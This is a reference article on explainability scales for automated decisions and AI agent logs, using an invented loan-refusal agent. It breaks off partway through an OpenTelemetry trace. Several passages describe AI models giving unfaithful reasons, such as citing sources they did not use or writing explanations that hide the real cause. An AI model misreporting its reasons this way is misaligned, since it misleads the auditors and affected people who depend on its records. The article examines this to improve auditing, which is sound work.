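# Levels of explainability for automated decisions and AI agent logs

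## Automated decisions, agent logs and explanations

An automated decision is a decision about a person or an action that software makes wholly or largely by itself. Lenders use such software to approve or refuse credit, employers use it to filter job applicants, and some American courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The software can be as simple as a checklist or as complicated as a large neural network. Some legal definitions, including the one in the European Union's data protection law, cover only decisions made with no human involvement. Wider definitions also cover systems that recommend an outcome for an official to approve.

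People affected by an automated decision often want to know why it was made. What they can find out depends on what the system records, which may be only the outcome, a list of the software's actions, a few sentences of reasons, or a full set of branching tests, including the branches not taken. People call all of these "explanations", and the technical vocabulary is not much more consistent. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from Britain's academy of sciences, lists five common terms (interpretable, explainable, transparent, justifiable, contestable) and notes that their usage is inconsistent. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reserves "interpretability" for insight into a model's internal workings, which mostly concerns developers and auditors, and "explainability" for reasons that make sense to the people a decision affects. Many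 other researchers treat the two words as synonyms.

### Agents, logs and traces

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a program that the model can start, such as a database search or a payment system. A language model alone only produces text, but an agent can use its tools to change things in the world.

Where exactly agents begin is a matter of dispute. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 deployed agents and declined to pick a definition. They applied four working criteria instead:

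- autonomy: the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from a user
- goal complexity: in practice, it can reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions
- environmental interaction: it can choose tools and write to a computer, not merely converse
- generality: it copes with vague instructions and new tasks

The generality criterion suits a catalogue of general-purpose products. It would exclude an agent that only processes loans, even though that agent's refusals need explaining as much as any others.

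Older predictive software takes in some facts and returns one answer. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write this as y = f(x), and contrast it with an agent run, which they write as a sequence:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s is the agent's internal state at each step (roughly, what it has gathered so far), a is the action it takes, and o is what it observes as a result. An invented run by an airline's customer-service agent might go like this:

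1. A passenger asks to move a booking from Tuesday to Thursday.
2. The agent calls the reservations tool, which returns the flight and the fare class.
3. The agent calls the search tool, which returns two Thursday flights with free seats.
4. The agent calls the fare-rules tool, which returns a change fee of $50.
5. The agent quotes the fee and the passenger accepts.
6. The agent calls the rebooking tool, which returns a confirmation number.

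If the agent misreads the fare class at step 2, it looks up the wrong rule at step 4 and charges the wrong fee at step 6. Someone who examines only step 6 will find a well-formed tool call. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore seek to explain the whole sequence rather than any single prediction.

A log is the record that software writes as it runs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes agent logs as semi-structured. Small pieces of code wrapped around each model call and tool call write the entries. The logging framework fixes part of each entry, such as the type of step, the name of the model and the step that triggered it. The rest is free text: the user's question, the documents the agent retrieved and the model's messages. An execution trace is the time-ordered record of one agent run, with its model calls, tool calls and results. The airline list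 is a simplified trace that omits the timestamps and identifiers.

Developers choose what goes into a log. *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework for agents, sorts this into cognitive (the agent's reasoning), operational (what it executed) and contextual (its surroundings) material. In the logging research that Wang, Sun and colleagues reviewed, most approaches record inputs and outputs, but fewer record reasoning or the permissions under which the agent acted. This is because logging code can copy a tool's input and output directly from the call, while reasoning and permissions are logged only if someone arranges to expose them.

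### An invented loan refusal

The following case is invented. A person applies to a lender for a loan, and the lender leaves the decision to an AI agent. The agent pulls the applicant's credit file, checks the lender's policy and refuses. The applicant's debt payments take 46% of income, and the applicant has missed two payments. All that the applicant sees is this:

> Thank you for your application. We are unable to offer you a loan.

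Real credit scoring relies on the same kind of facts. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the American scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The factors include debt ratio and the number of late payments. The invented notice contains neither, so the applicant cannot tell whether the agent opened the right person's file, whether the debts or the late payments counted against them, or what to change before applying again.

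### Records, explanations and readable models

The lender could start by handing over the log, which would record what happened, including which file the agent fetched, which policy it opened and its refusal. This would show whether the agent used the right file, but not what led to the refusal. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to trace evidence through agent runs, separates what happened from what influenced the outcome, and both of these from what evidence supports it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. In the loan case, the log may show that the missed payments reached the agent before it refused. Finding out whether the agent would have approved the loan without them requires running the case again with the missed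 payments removed, or doing something equivalent.

The same survey grades the links in a record by where they came from. The software around the agent emits some of them directly. A person or another model infers others afterwards. The agent declares the rest, for example by citing a document as its source. These declared links are the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it did not use. The agent's written reasoning is also a declaration, because it is text the model produced and not an observation of the computation that led to the answer.

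An explanation of why a system made a decision is a claim about what caused it. Lipton divides the field by two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?", and places most explanations under the second. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction, between how a model functions internally and how it behaved and why. An after-the-fact explanation can be useful without showing how the model works internally. Lipton points out that people give reasons for their own choices even though no one can read the algorithm in their brains.

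One common way to explain an opaque model is to fit a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this is a mistake for high-stakes decisions. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and one that always agreed would make the original redundant. A surrogate can also make the same predictions as the original for different reasons. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce the predictions quite well with a rule about race that the original does not contain. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts, of depending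 on race.

Rudin's alternative is a model whose workings people can read directly, so it needs no separate explanation. Her example is a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes, yet predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Her argument is strongest for tidy data with meaningful fields, such as a credit file. It is weaker for an agent whose decision passes through a language model, because nobody can read a language model like a list of rules. A lender could still use a readable model to make the decision and a language model to fetch files and draft letters.

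A model's readability depends on its size as well as its type. A model passes Lipton's strict test if a person could use its input and parameters to work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. A very deep decision tree and a weighted sum over thousands of factors both fail, while a compact neural network may do better than either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) also caution, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody still has to verify.

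### One case or the whole system

A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, while a global explanation describes how the system makes decisions in general. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as an example of a local question, and notes that answering it gives no understanding of the system as a whole. For a lender, a global explanation could be the full scoring formula or a description of how approval rates change with debt.

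Even a correct local explanation may be one of many. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves a result about sufficient explanations, which list facts that would fix the outcome whatever the other facts were. The model as a whole has a unique minimal explanation of this kind, while the number for a single decision can grow exponentially. In the loan case, if debt payments of 46% and two missed payments would each have led to refusal alone, the lender could give the applicant either reason, and it would be true and sufficient. An applicant who was told only one reason and fixed it would be refused again.

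Inference in the other direction, from the system to the case, is just as risky. Chaduvula and colleagues took an agent's runs on 50 airline customer-service tasks and had a language model check each trace for typical faults. One fault was losing track of the state of the booking. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, and runs that had it succeeded 37.5% of the time, against 73.5% for the rest. An operator deciding what to repair would want to know that. But some runs had the fault and succeeded anyway, and nearly half of the failures did not have it, so the pattern cannot explain why a particular passenger's rebooking went wrong. Somebody has to read that passenger's trace. (Fifty runs is also a small sample, and the labels are another model's judgement.)

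### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose the lender now adds to its letter that the applicant missed two payments. The statement is true, and it is a plausible explanation because most people would accept missed payments as a reason to refuse a loan. But it is unfaithful if a clean payment record would not have changed the decision and lower debts would have led to approval despite the missed payments.

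Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision, while plausibility is how convincing people find it. The distinction is older than Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, but they made the case for keeping the two apart. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, worse than an odd-looking one that leads the judge to ask questions.

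Readers therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations does not prove that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

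Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation, because it simplifies, loses information and will diverge from the model on some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input, rather than classify it as faithful or unfaithful. This has proved difficult because no one can observe a language model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the tests' conclusions can vary across tasks and models. The difficulty matters most for agents, which easily produce fluent reasons. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that the reasoning a model writes before its answer often looks like a logical derivation but can omit factors that affected the result.

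### Who reads them

Raza and colleagues list five groups with an interest in an agent's records: end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties. They propose giving each group its own view of one shared trace. The loan refusal has at least four readers, who want different things from it.

Raza and colleagues reduce the questions of people affected by a decision, here the applicant, to three: why did I get this result, how did the agent arrive at it, and what does it mean for me? The Royal Society adds, from psychology, that people tend to ask for contrasts, so the applicant wants to know why the lender refused rather than approved. It also describes citizens' juries from 2018 whose members cared more about explanations when someone would need one to challenge a decision or change their own behaviour. A refused borrower may well want to do both. A local explanation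 in plain language serves that purpose if it is faithful, but the full trace probably does not.

Operators, the staff who run the agent for the lender, want to know whether it works. They need the detailed trace of a single bad run to check whether the agent opened the right file and the current version of the policy. To see which step fails most often, they also need global patterns across thousands of runs.

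An auditor has to check whether the lender's decisions comply with its policy and the law without relying on the lender's word. The auditor uses the trace as evidence, but the lender holds it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared agent-logging systems and found no reported protection against later alteration of traces in any of them. Without such protection, the auditor has to trust that the lender hasn't changed the trace.

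An accident investigator is called in after something has gone wrong, for example when the lender discovers that its agent has spent a month refusing applicants based on other people's credit files. Raza and colleagues do not list investigators separately, but investigators need more than auditors do. They have to identify which step caused the harm, which is again a claim about what would have happened if that step had been different. Reading the log can narrow the search, but testing the answer requires replaying the run with the suspect step changed. That is possible only if somebody kept the original inputs, the tools' responses and the exact version of the model.

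## Published scales of explainability

Standards bodies, companies and researchers have tried to grade how much a system discloses about its decisions. Most of their scales start at 0 or 1 and rise towards an ideal of full disclosure, but they grade different things: how much the system records, which questions people can get answered, or how much of the system's workings people can see.

### The FINOS tiers for financial firms

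The scale that fits the loan refusal most closely is FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, also known as control MI-21. It belongs to an AI governance framework that the foundation, which promotes open-source software in finance, maintains for financial firms. It has four tiers:

- Tier 0, zero data retention: The firm keeps only basic security logs, such as failed logins, and relies on people to check the agent's work. It also writes down why it chose to keep so little. This tier is meant for low-stakes work and for cases where a leak of stored data would do more harm than an audit trail would do good.
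- Tier 1, basic flow reconstruction: The firm logs prompts, input data, timestamps, tool calls and the final decision, so that engineers can reproduce a run in a test environment. They can establish what happened but not why.
- Tier 2, explicit reasoning: The agent also writes out its reasoning before it calls a tool. The log gains explanations in ordinary language and, where feasible, confidence scores and an analysis of alternatives. Suitable uses include customer-facing decisions and regulated activities that require an explanation.
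- Tier 3, comprehensive audit trail: The firm adds detailed documentation of the reasoning, including decision trees, and the full context of the decision. It monitors the agent in real time and protects the log so that tampering shows. This tier is for high-risk transactions, safety-critical applications and fully autonomous systems.

The loan refusal qualifies for both tier 2, because it is a customer-facing decision, and tier 3, because an agent makes it by itself. FINOS leaves the choice of tier to the firm, which must at least document its risk analysis. Each step up from tier 1 costs more, since the model has to generate extra text and the firm has to store it. A firm cannot fully reach tier 3 if its model provider hides the model's internal reasoning.

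In tier 2, if the agent writes its reasoning before it calls the tool that issues the refusal, it cannot adjust the reasoning afterwards to suit the result. The reasoning can still be wrong about what caused the model's decision.

Tier 3 combines decision trees with tamper-evident logging, though a firm could have either without the other. Decision trees give the reader more information about a decision, while tamper-evident logging only gives the reader grounds for believing the rest of the record. FINOS distinguishes tamper-resistance, which makes records hard to alter, from tamper-evidence, which lets an outsider detect an alteration. One way to make a log tamper-evident is to include in each entry a short digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. A lender that controls the whole log could recompute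 every fingerprint, so the chain is stronger if the lender regularly deposits the latest one in an outside log that nobody can rewrite. A lender could also protect a tier 1 log this way, and an auditor might prefer that to an unprotected log with detailed reasons.

### IEEE 7001 and its five groups of readers

In March 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published IEEE 7001, a standard with a transparency scale for autonomous systems of every kind, from robot toys to software that recommends loans. Its standards association, IEEE SA, lists the standard as active (IEEE SA, 2022). IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each of five groups: users, certifiers, investigators, expert advisers in legal proceedings and the broader public. Below these is level 0, which means no transparency.

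*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explained the standard's design while it was still a draft. The draft treats transparency as a transfer of information to a particular group. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the group can use. Each level is defined by a property, and an assessor only has to establish whether the system has it. The working group chose five levels as a compromise between making fine distinctions and keeping the levels easy to tell apart. It set level 1 at what well-designed systems already offered and some of the higher levels beyond what was then technically possible.

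The paper gives shortened tables for two of the groups, worded for robots only:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A user manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
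| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the interactive simulation instead of the manual, and a robot could have a "why" function without a manual. The same number also means different things in the two columns. At level 3, a user can ask for a reason, while an investigator gets a list of decisions but no reasons until level 4.

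The published standard differs from the 2021 paper at the top of the users' scale. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly later draft of the standard, and the content relevant to that study did not change significantly before publication. In that draft, level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. The wording also covers autonomous systems in general. Level 1 is accessible information about general principles and scenarios, instead of the robot's manual in the 2021 paper, and level 4 is a brief explanation of the system's activity in a given situation.

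One of the standard's examples is a credit-scoring system whose operator wants to explain its decisions to loan applicants. According to Schor and colleagues, the standard does not recommend levels 4 or 5 for users in that case. An applicant could therefore learn why the lender refused the loan, but the lender would not have to let the applicant ask what would have happened with lower debts.

The same researchers showed each of 22 designers of automated systems one level, from 1 to 3, in either the credit example or one about content moderation. Four thought the level appropriate, eleven thought it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not think it appropriate. Several complained that they could not tell what the level required, and one asked about the level 3 explanation, "which granularity do you go for?" The sample was small and mostly European, and standards this broad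 are not meant to be design manuals. But the levels are meant to be testable, and a designer who cannot tell how detailed an explanation has to be will struggle to test whether it meets the level.

IEEE 7001 grades a system separately for each group of stakeholders. Winfield and colleagues assess a fictional talking teddy bear and give it levels 1 and 2 for users, 1 for the public, and 2 for each of the three expert groups. They warn that calling a product "compliant" would be misleading, because level 1 for one group is enough for compliance. For a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner, they specify no more than level 3 for investigators. They argue that a machine with few behaviours and no ability to learn does not need to log its reasons, an argument that would hardly apply to a loan agent built on a language model.

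In practice, a log can easily record decisions without the reasons for them. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts a standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. Each entry of operational data must include the robot's clock time and a checksum for detecting errors, but the field for a decision and its reason is optional, as are those for sensors and motors. A recorder can therefore comply with the draft and contain no reasons. The draft also allows data to flow only from robot to recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a robot would break this rule if it consulted the recorder to answer a user's "why did you just do that?"

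### Scales of access, awareness and motive

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, sets out six capabilities that an agent should have. One is transparency, which the paper divides into three tiers by depth of access to the agent. At the first, "algorithmic", people can see how information flows through the agent by design, for example by reading its code and the standing instructions given to its model. At the second, "verbalized", the agent explains its actions in words or code. At the third, "mechanistic", the explanation comes from inspecting the agent's components, including the neurons of its network.

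The tiers are progressive, so an agent must satisfy the lower ones before it can claim a higher one. If the lender kept its agent's code and instructions secret, the agent would not reach tier 1, even if it explained every refusal in detail. Publishing them would earn tier 1 but tell the applicant nothing about the particular refusal. Tier 1 is a global explanation, while tier 2 is mostly local.

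Two further scales come from research on how people supervise machines, and both build on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness. In her account, a person who is aware of a situation perceives what is there, understands what it means and can project what will happen next. In OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a collection of workshop papers, Vered and colleagues turn these steps into a four-level Endsley-based Transparency Model:

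- Level 0: the agent's decision alone
- Level 1: the input as the agent perceived it
- Level 2: the immediate inferences that the agent drew from the input
- Level 3: the agent's predictions, with their uncertainty

For the loan, level 1 would show debt payments of 46% and two missed payments. Level 2 might add that the applicant could not afford further repayments, and level 3 might add the agent's estimate of how likely a default was. The phrase "as the agent perceived it" is useful because, if the agent misread the file, the explanation would show the misread figure and the applicant could spot the error.

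The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory introduced in 2014, is closely related to the Endsley-based model and has three levels. The first level shows a supervisor the agent's goals, current state and proposed action. The second adds the reasoning behind the action, and the third adds projected outcomes and their uncertainty. The model starts with what the agent is trying to do, whereas the Endsley-based model starts with what the agent has taken in. Researchers have used both scales in experiments on whether disclosure helps supervisors.

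Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, borrow their levels from the study of animal behaviour. Biologists who watch a monkey give an alarm call can suppose that it is merely reacting to a snake, that it wants something, or that it has some idea of what other monkeys think. The corresponding explanations of a self-driving car run as follows:

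- Reactive: which of its immediate inputs led to the decision ("there was an obstacle in the lane")
- Disposition: which goals, beliefs or memories lay behind it ("the exit was approaching, so I stayed in the right lane")
- Social: what the car took others to intend ("the pedestrian seemed about to cross")
- Cultural: what the car took others to expect of it ("I had right of way, so the pedestrian would expect me to continue")

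A fifth type, the meta-explanation, sits alongside these levels and describes how the system produced or selected its explanation. The levels rank explanations by the complexity of the causes they mention, which is a poor guide to the quality of the record. A decision tree that sorts loan applications has no goals beyond producing an answer, so Dazeley and colleagues would expect only reactive explanations from it, even if a person could read the whole tree.

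### What rises from level to level

| Scale | From lowest to highest | What mainly rises |
|---|---|---|
| FINOS MI-21 | Security logs only; data flows; reasoning; full audit trail with decision trees | Amount recorded, with protection against tampering at the top |
| IEEE 7001, end users | Nothing; manual; interactive material; "why?"; "what if?"; continuous explanation | Questions answered |
| IEEE 7001, accident investigators (2021 draft) | Nothing; scene recording; inputs and outputs; decisions; reasons; viewing tools | Amount recorded |
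| ADEPTS transparency | Code and instructions; reasons in words; internal mechanisms | Depth of access |
| Endsley-based model | Decision; perceived input; inferences; predictions | Questions answered |
| Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency | Goals and actions; reasoning; projected outcomes | Questions answered |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Inputs; motives; others' intentions; others' expectations | Questions answered, about more complex causes |

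A supplier who advertises "level 3 explainability" could mean a tamper-evident audit trail, a button that gives the reason for the last action, a list of decisions without reasons, or a view of the neurons in a network. These have so little in common that the number is useless without the name of the scale. Conversion between scales does not work well either. The lender's agent might keep a full log with written reasoning, which is tier 2 for FINOS, and show the applicant none of it, which is level 0 for a user under IEEE 7001. (Some scales with similar numbering do not grade explanations at all. Canada's impact levels for government decisions, for example, grade how much a decision could affect people.)

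### A scoresheet without a score

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, do without levels. Their one-page form has separate entries for the following properties:

- basic access: whether source code and training data are available, and whether people can consult the developers and trusted experts in the field
- veracity: whether explanations match the system's real reasoning (low, high or not applicable), and what somebody has done to ensure it
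- global explanations: whether people can find out how the system works and how well
- features of local explanations: whether they adapt to the individual, allow follow-up questions, and give the system's confidence and the range of cases to which the explanation applies
- concepts: whether explanations use examples, input features, goals, beliefs, preferences and so on
- question types: among others "why?", "why not?", "what if?", "how to be?" (what would have to change to get another outcome) and "how to still be?" (what could change without affecting the outcome)
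- automation: whether the system generates the explanation or a person has to piece it together

The form gives no total score, although its name suggests one. Before filling it in, an assessor must identify who needs the explanations and what could go wrong, because the same manual may be adequate for a customer but useless to a certifier.

Winikoff and colleagues tried the form on six systems and found differences that a single grade would hide. ChatGPT, when asked for travel tips, answered a wide range of questions about its recommendations, but nobody could tell whether the answers reflected its actual reasons. A service robot that plans its tasks logged what it did and why. Its explanations were reliable because they came directly from the planner, but the developers had to extract them by hand. In a taxi-scheduling system, one module produced reliable explanations and another produced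 none, so the system's entry for veracity needed a footnote.

The form also improves on IEEE 7001 in places. The standard's example of an AI that helps doctors with diagnoses requires interactive information and answers to "why?" and "what if?". The scoresheet also covers two questions that the example leaves out: how to tell whether an answer was the real reason, and whether the system should give its confidence. One suggested check on veracity is to look for two cases with different outcomes where the explanation mentions only facts the cases share. If the lender refuses one applicant with two missed payments and approves another who also has two, the missed payments alone cannot explain the refusal.

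Only its three creators had used the scoresheet when they published it, so nobody knows whether two assessors would fill it in the same way. It is also less convenient than a number. A bank can write "tier 2 or above" into a contract, but with the scoresheet it has to decide which entries matter, although someone has to do the same thinking to choose a tier sensibly.

### Levels 0 to 4

An ordering is still useful for discussing kinds of record one at a time. The five levels below are a synthesis made for this reference, and no standards body has adopted them. They describe what a person receives about one decision.

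| Level | Kind of record | What it contains in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outcome only | The letter refusing the loan |
| 1 | Action record: a log of what the system received, did and returned, without reasons | Which credit file the agent fetched, which policy it opened, when, what came back, and the refusal |
| 2 | Stated reasons: text that says why the system made the decision, written before or after it | "We refused the loan because your debt payments are too high for your income" |
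| 3 | Structured decision record: a log entry with separate fields for evidence, rule applied, confidence and rejected alternatives | Debt payments of 46%, the policy rule on debt, a confidence figure, and a smaller loan as the rejected alternative |
| 4 | Explicit decision tree: a branching set of tests that leads from the facts of a case to an outcome | Tests on debt and missed payments, with the applicant's path marked and the outcomes of the other branches visible |

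Level 1 is close to tier 1 of the FINOS scale, and level 2 is close to the central requirement of tier 2. Confidence scores and alternatives, which are optional in tier 2, have their own level here because a record with separate fields lets a reader check very different things than a short reason does. Level 4 corresponds to one part of tier 3. The ordering leaves out access to the inside of a neural network. It also leaves out protection against tampering, since that can apply to any level.

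### Do the levels form a true order?

One way to rank two records is to compare the questions a reader can answer from each. Record A ranks at least as high as record B if a reader can answer every question from A that they can answer from B, and strictly higher if they can also answer more. This avoids having to weigh one question against another. A true ranking of all records would require that, for any two of them, the questions answerable from one include all those answerable from the other.

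Level 0 passes the test as the lowest level. Any record that includes the outcome lets a reader answer everything that the bare outcome does. Above it the trouble starts at once. Take a complete action record of the loan refusal, with no reasons, and a one-line reason with no record behind it:

| Question | Action record alone | One-line reason alone |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender refuse the loan? | Yes | Yes |
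| Whose credit file did the agent fetch? | Yes | No |
| Which version of the policy did it open? | Yes | No |
| What reason does the lender give? | No | Yes |

Neither set of questions contains the other, so neither record ranks above the other. Mathematicians call this a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others cannot. An auditor who suspects that files were mixed up would choose the log, while an applicant deciding which debt to pay off would choose the sentence.

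The log shows the applicant's figures and the policy, but a reader who applies the policy to the figures learns only the reason the agent should have had. If ordinary software applied the policy as fixed rules, and the log identified the exact version of the program, a reader could rerun it with different figures and recover the real reason. With a language model, the policy and figures are much weaker evidence of the real reason, because the agent may have read the policy and then given weight to something else in the file.

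The higher levels have the same problem. A structured record ranks above a one-line reason if its fields include that reason, but a longer prose explanation might mention an exception that the record has no field for. A decision tree shows what would have happened with lower debts, which a structured record doesn't have to show. But the record may identify the document that supplied the 46%, whereas a tree alone only tests the figure it is given.

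Making each level include everything below it would put the levels in order, because the sets of questions would then be nested by definition. FINOS does this from tier 1 upwards, as the 2021 paper does for accident investigators. But a letter with a reason and no accessible log would then fall back to level 0, alongside a letter that gives no reason, though the applicant can plainly do more with the first letter. Levels 0 to 4 therefore name kinds of record, and a system can supply several of them together. The assessment of the teddy bear already handles users' levels this way, by listing levels 1 and 2 where both are present. A lender that kept a log and sent a reason would have levels 1 and 2, and one that sent only the reason would have level 2.

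### Why a higher level need not be more faithful

The ranking test counts the questions for which a reader gets an answer, whether or not the answer is true. Counting only true answers would be better, but nobody can identify them from the record alone.

Moving up a level can make a record less faithful. Logging code copies the entries of an action record from the agent's calls, but a language model usually writes the reasons at level 2 and many of the fields at level 3, and each added field is another statement the model could get wrong. Members of the working group behind IEEE 7001 disagreed over whether a plain log was enough or whether people needed an explanation in context. Winfield and colleagues report the worry that such an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and could introduce bias or error.

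Dazeley and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for explanations that people accept may learn to give the most satisfying explanation instead of the most accurate one. This problem can easily arise at their social and cultural levels, because a driver may find "I thought you were about to cross" very persuasive whether or not any such prediction affected the car. The second ADEPTS tier carries the same risk. D'Oro and colleagues illustrate that tier with a "faithful" chain of thought, or written reasoning, but reasoning can be fluent without reflecting how the system reached its decision.

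Decision trees show the difference most clearly. If the lender's software decides by running the applicant's figures through a tree, the tree is a faithful account of that step because it is the procedure the software followed. FINOS also recommends generating visual decision trees of an agent's reasoning, but those trees show what the agent wrote. Suppose the model refused the loan because of the applicant's employer, but wrote only about debts and missed payments. The tree would have branches for those two factors, and an applicant relying on it would wrongly conclude that lower debts and a clean payment record would have led to approval. The bare action record would at least show that the employer's name was in the file the agent read.

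## Records of outcomes and actions without reasons

Level 0 (the bare outcome) and level 1 (the action record) give no reason for a decision, so anyone who wants to know the reason has to infer it or investigate further. How much they can learn depends on what else they know and what the operator kept.

### What an outcome alone reveals

A single refusal letter shows almost nothing beyond the refusal. The letter would be the same even if a software fault had made the agent refuse everyone that afternoon.

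More outcomes help if facts about the people who received them are also available. A regulator with 10,000 loan outcomes and the applicants' ages and incomes can compare approval rates between groups. A sudden jump in refusals suggests a fault. If two nearly identical applicants get different answers, either the agent is inconsistent or it used a fact that the comparison left out. An applicant can also test whether a debt affects the decision by paying it off and applying again, though this may take months, and other entries in the credit file will probably have changed by then.

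An operator may have good reasons for keeping only outcomes. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI system logging, acknowledges that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. A log of loan decisions also creates another copy of the applicants' financial data that somebody could steal. If an agent only suggests titles for memos, its operator may never need a log, and the lowest FINOS tier allows for such cases. A less respectable motive is to leave refused applicants with little evidence if they want to sue, but the lender then also has little evidence if it needs to show that its agent followed the policy.

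The ISO/IEC draft also notes that developers often learn what they should have logged only after a system is running. A lender that starts logging in June, after discovering a problem, cannot recover what its agent did in May.

### An agent run as a tree of spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does as it runs. Its basic unit is the span, an entry with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of named values called attributes. Every span except the first in a run also carries the identifier of its parent, the span for the larger operation it belongs to. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree.

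The older conventions covered things like web requests and database queries, and they had no place for a prompt or a tool call by a model. In April 2024 OpenTelemetry formed a group to write conventions for generative AI, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from a database company. An agent run mostly consists of three kinds of span:

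| Span | What it times | Main attributes | Opt-in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of the agent | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model provider | Standing instructions; messages in and out |
| `chat` | One call to the model | Model requested; model that responded; sampling settings; token counts; why the model stopped | Standing instructions; messages in and out; list of available tools |
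| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name | Arguments; result |

Another span, `create_agent`, records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the operation's name and the model provider. It requires the agent's name and version only when they are available to the software, and it only recommends counts of tokens, the words or word fragments that models read and write.

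OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves the capture of prompts and outputs off by default, warning that they are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. According to Greptime, an operator who turns capture on can put the text on the span itself, where anyone with access to the traces can read it, or keep it in a separate store and put only a link on the span. The separate store can have its own access rules and deletion dates. Greptime, which sells a database for this purpose, reports that most teams end up using a separate store in production.

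A trace can break where an agent calls a tool on someone else's computer. Many agents call tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). By default, the agent and the tool's server produce separate traces with nothing to connect them. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions connect the two if both sides pass the trace's identifier along with the request. The lender's trace could then continue into the credit bureau's system, but only if the bureau cooperates.

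OpenTelemetry still lists the status of the conventions as "Development", which means that names and structures can change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release as of 21 August. Every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the conventions. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an auditor who searches a lender's traces for only the new name would miss every run that used the old one.

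### The loan refusal as an action record

Under these conventions, with content capture switched on, the invented refusal might look like this (simplified, with the model's messages left out):

```
invoke_agent loan-agent            14:02:10.0 – 14:02:16.1
├─ chat                            14:02:10.1 – 14:02:11.4   stopped to call a tool
├─ execute_tool get_credit_file    14:02:11.5 – 14:02:12.2
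│    arguments: applicant 1047
│    result: debt payments 46% of income; 2 missed payments; ...
├─ chat                            14:02:12.3 – 14:02:13.2   stopped to call a tool
├─ execute_tool open_policy        14:02:13.3 – 14:02:13.4
│    arguments: personal loans
│    result: lending policy, version 12, full text
├─ chat                            14:02:13.5 – 14:02:15.2   stopped to call a tool
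├─ execute_tool send_decision      14:02:15.3 – 14:02:15.5
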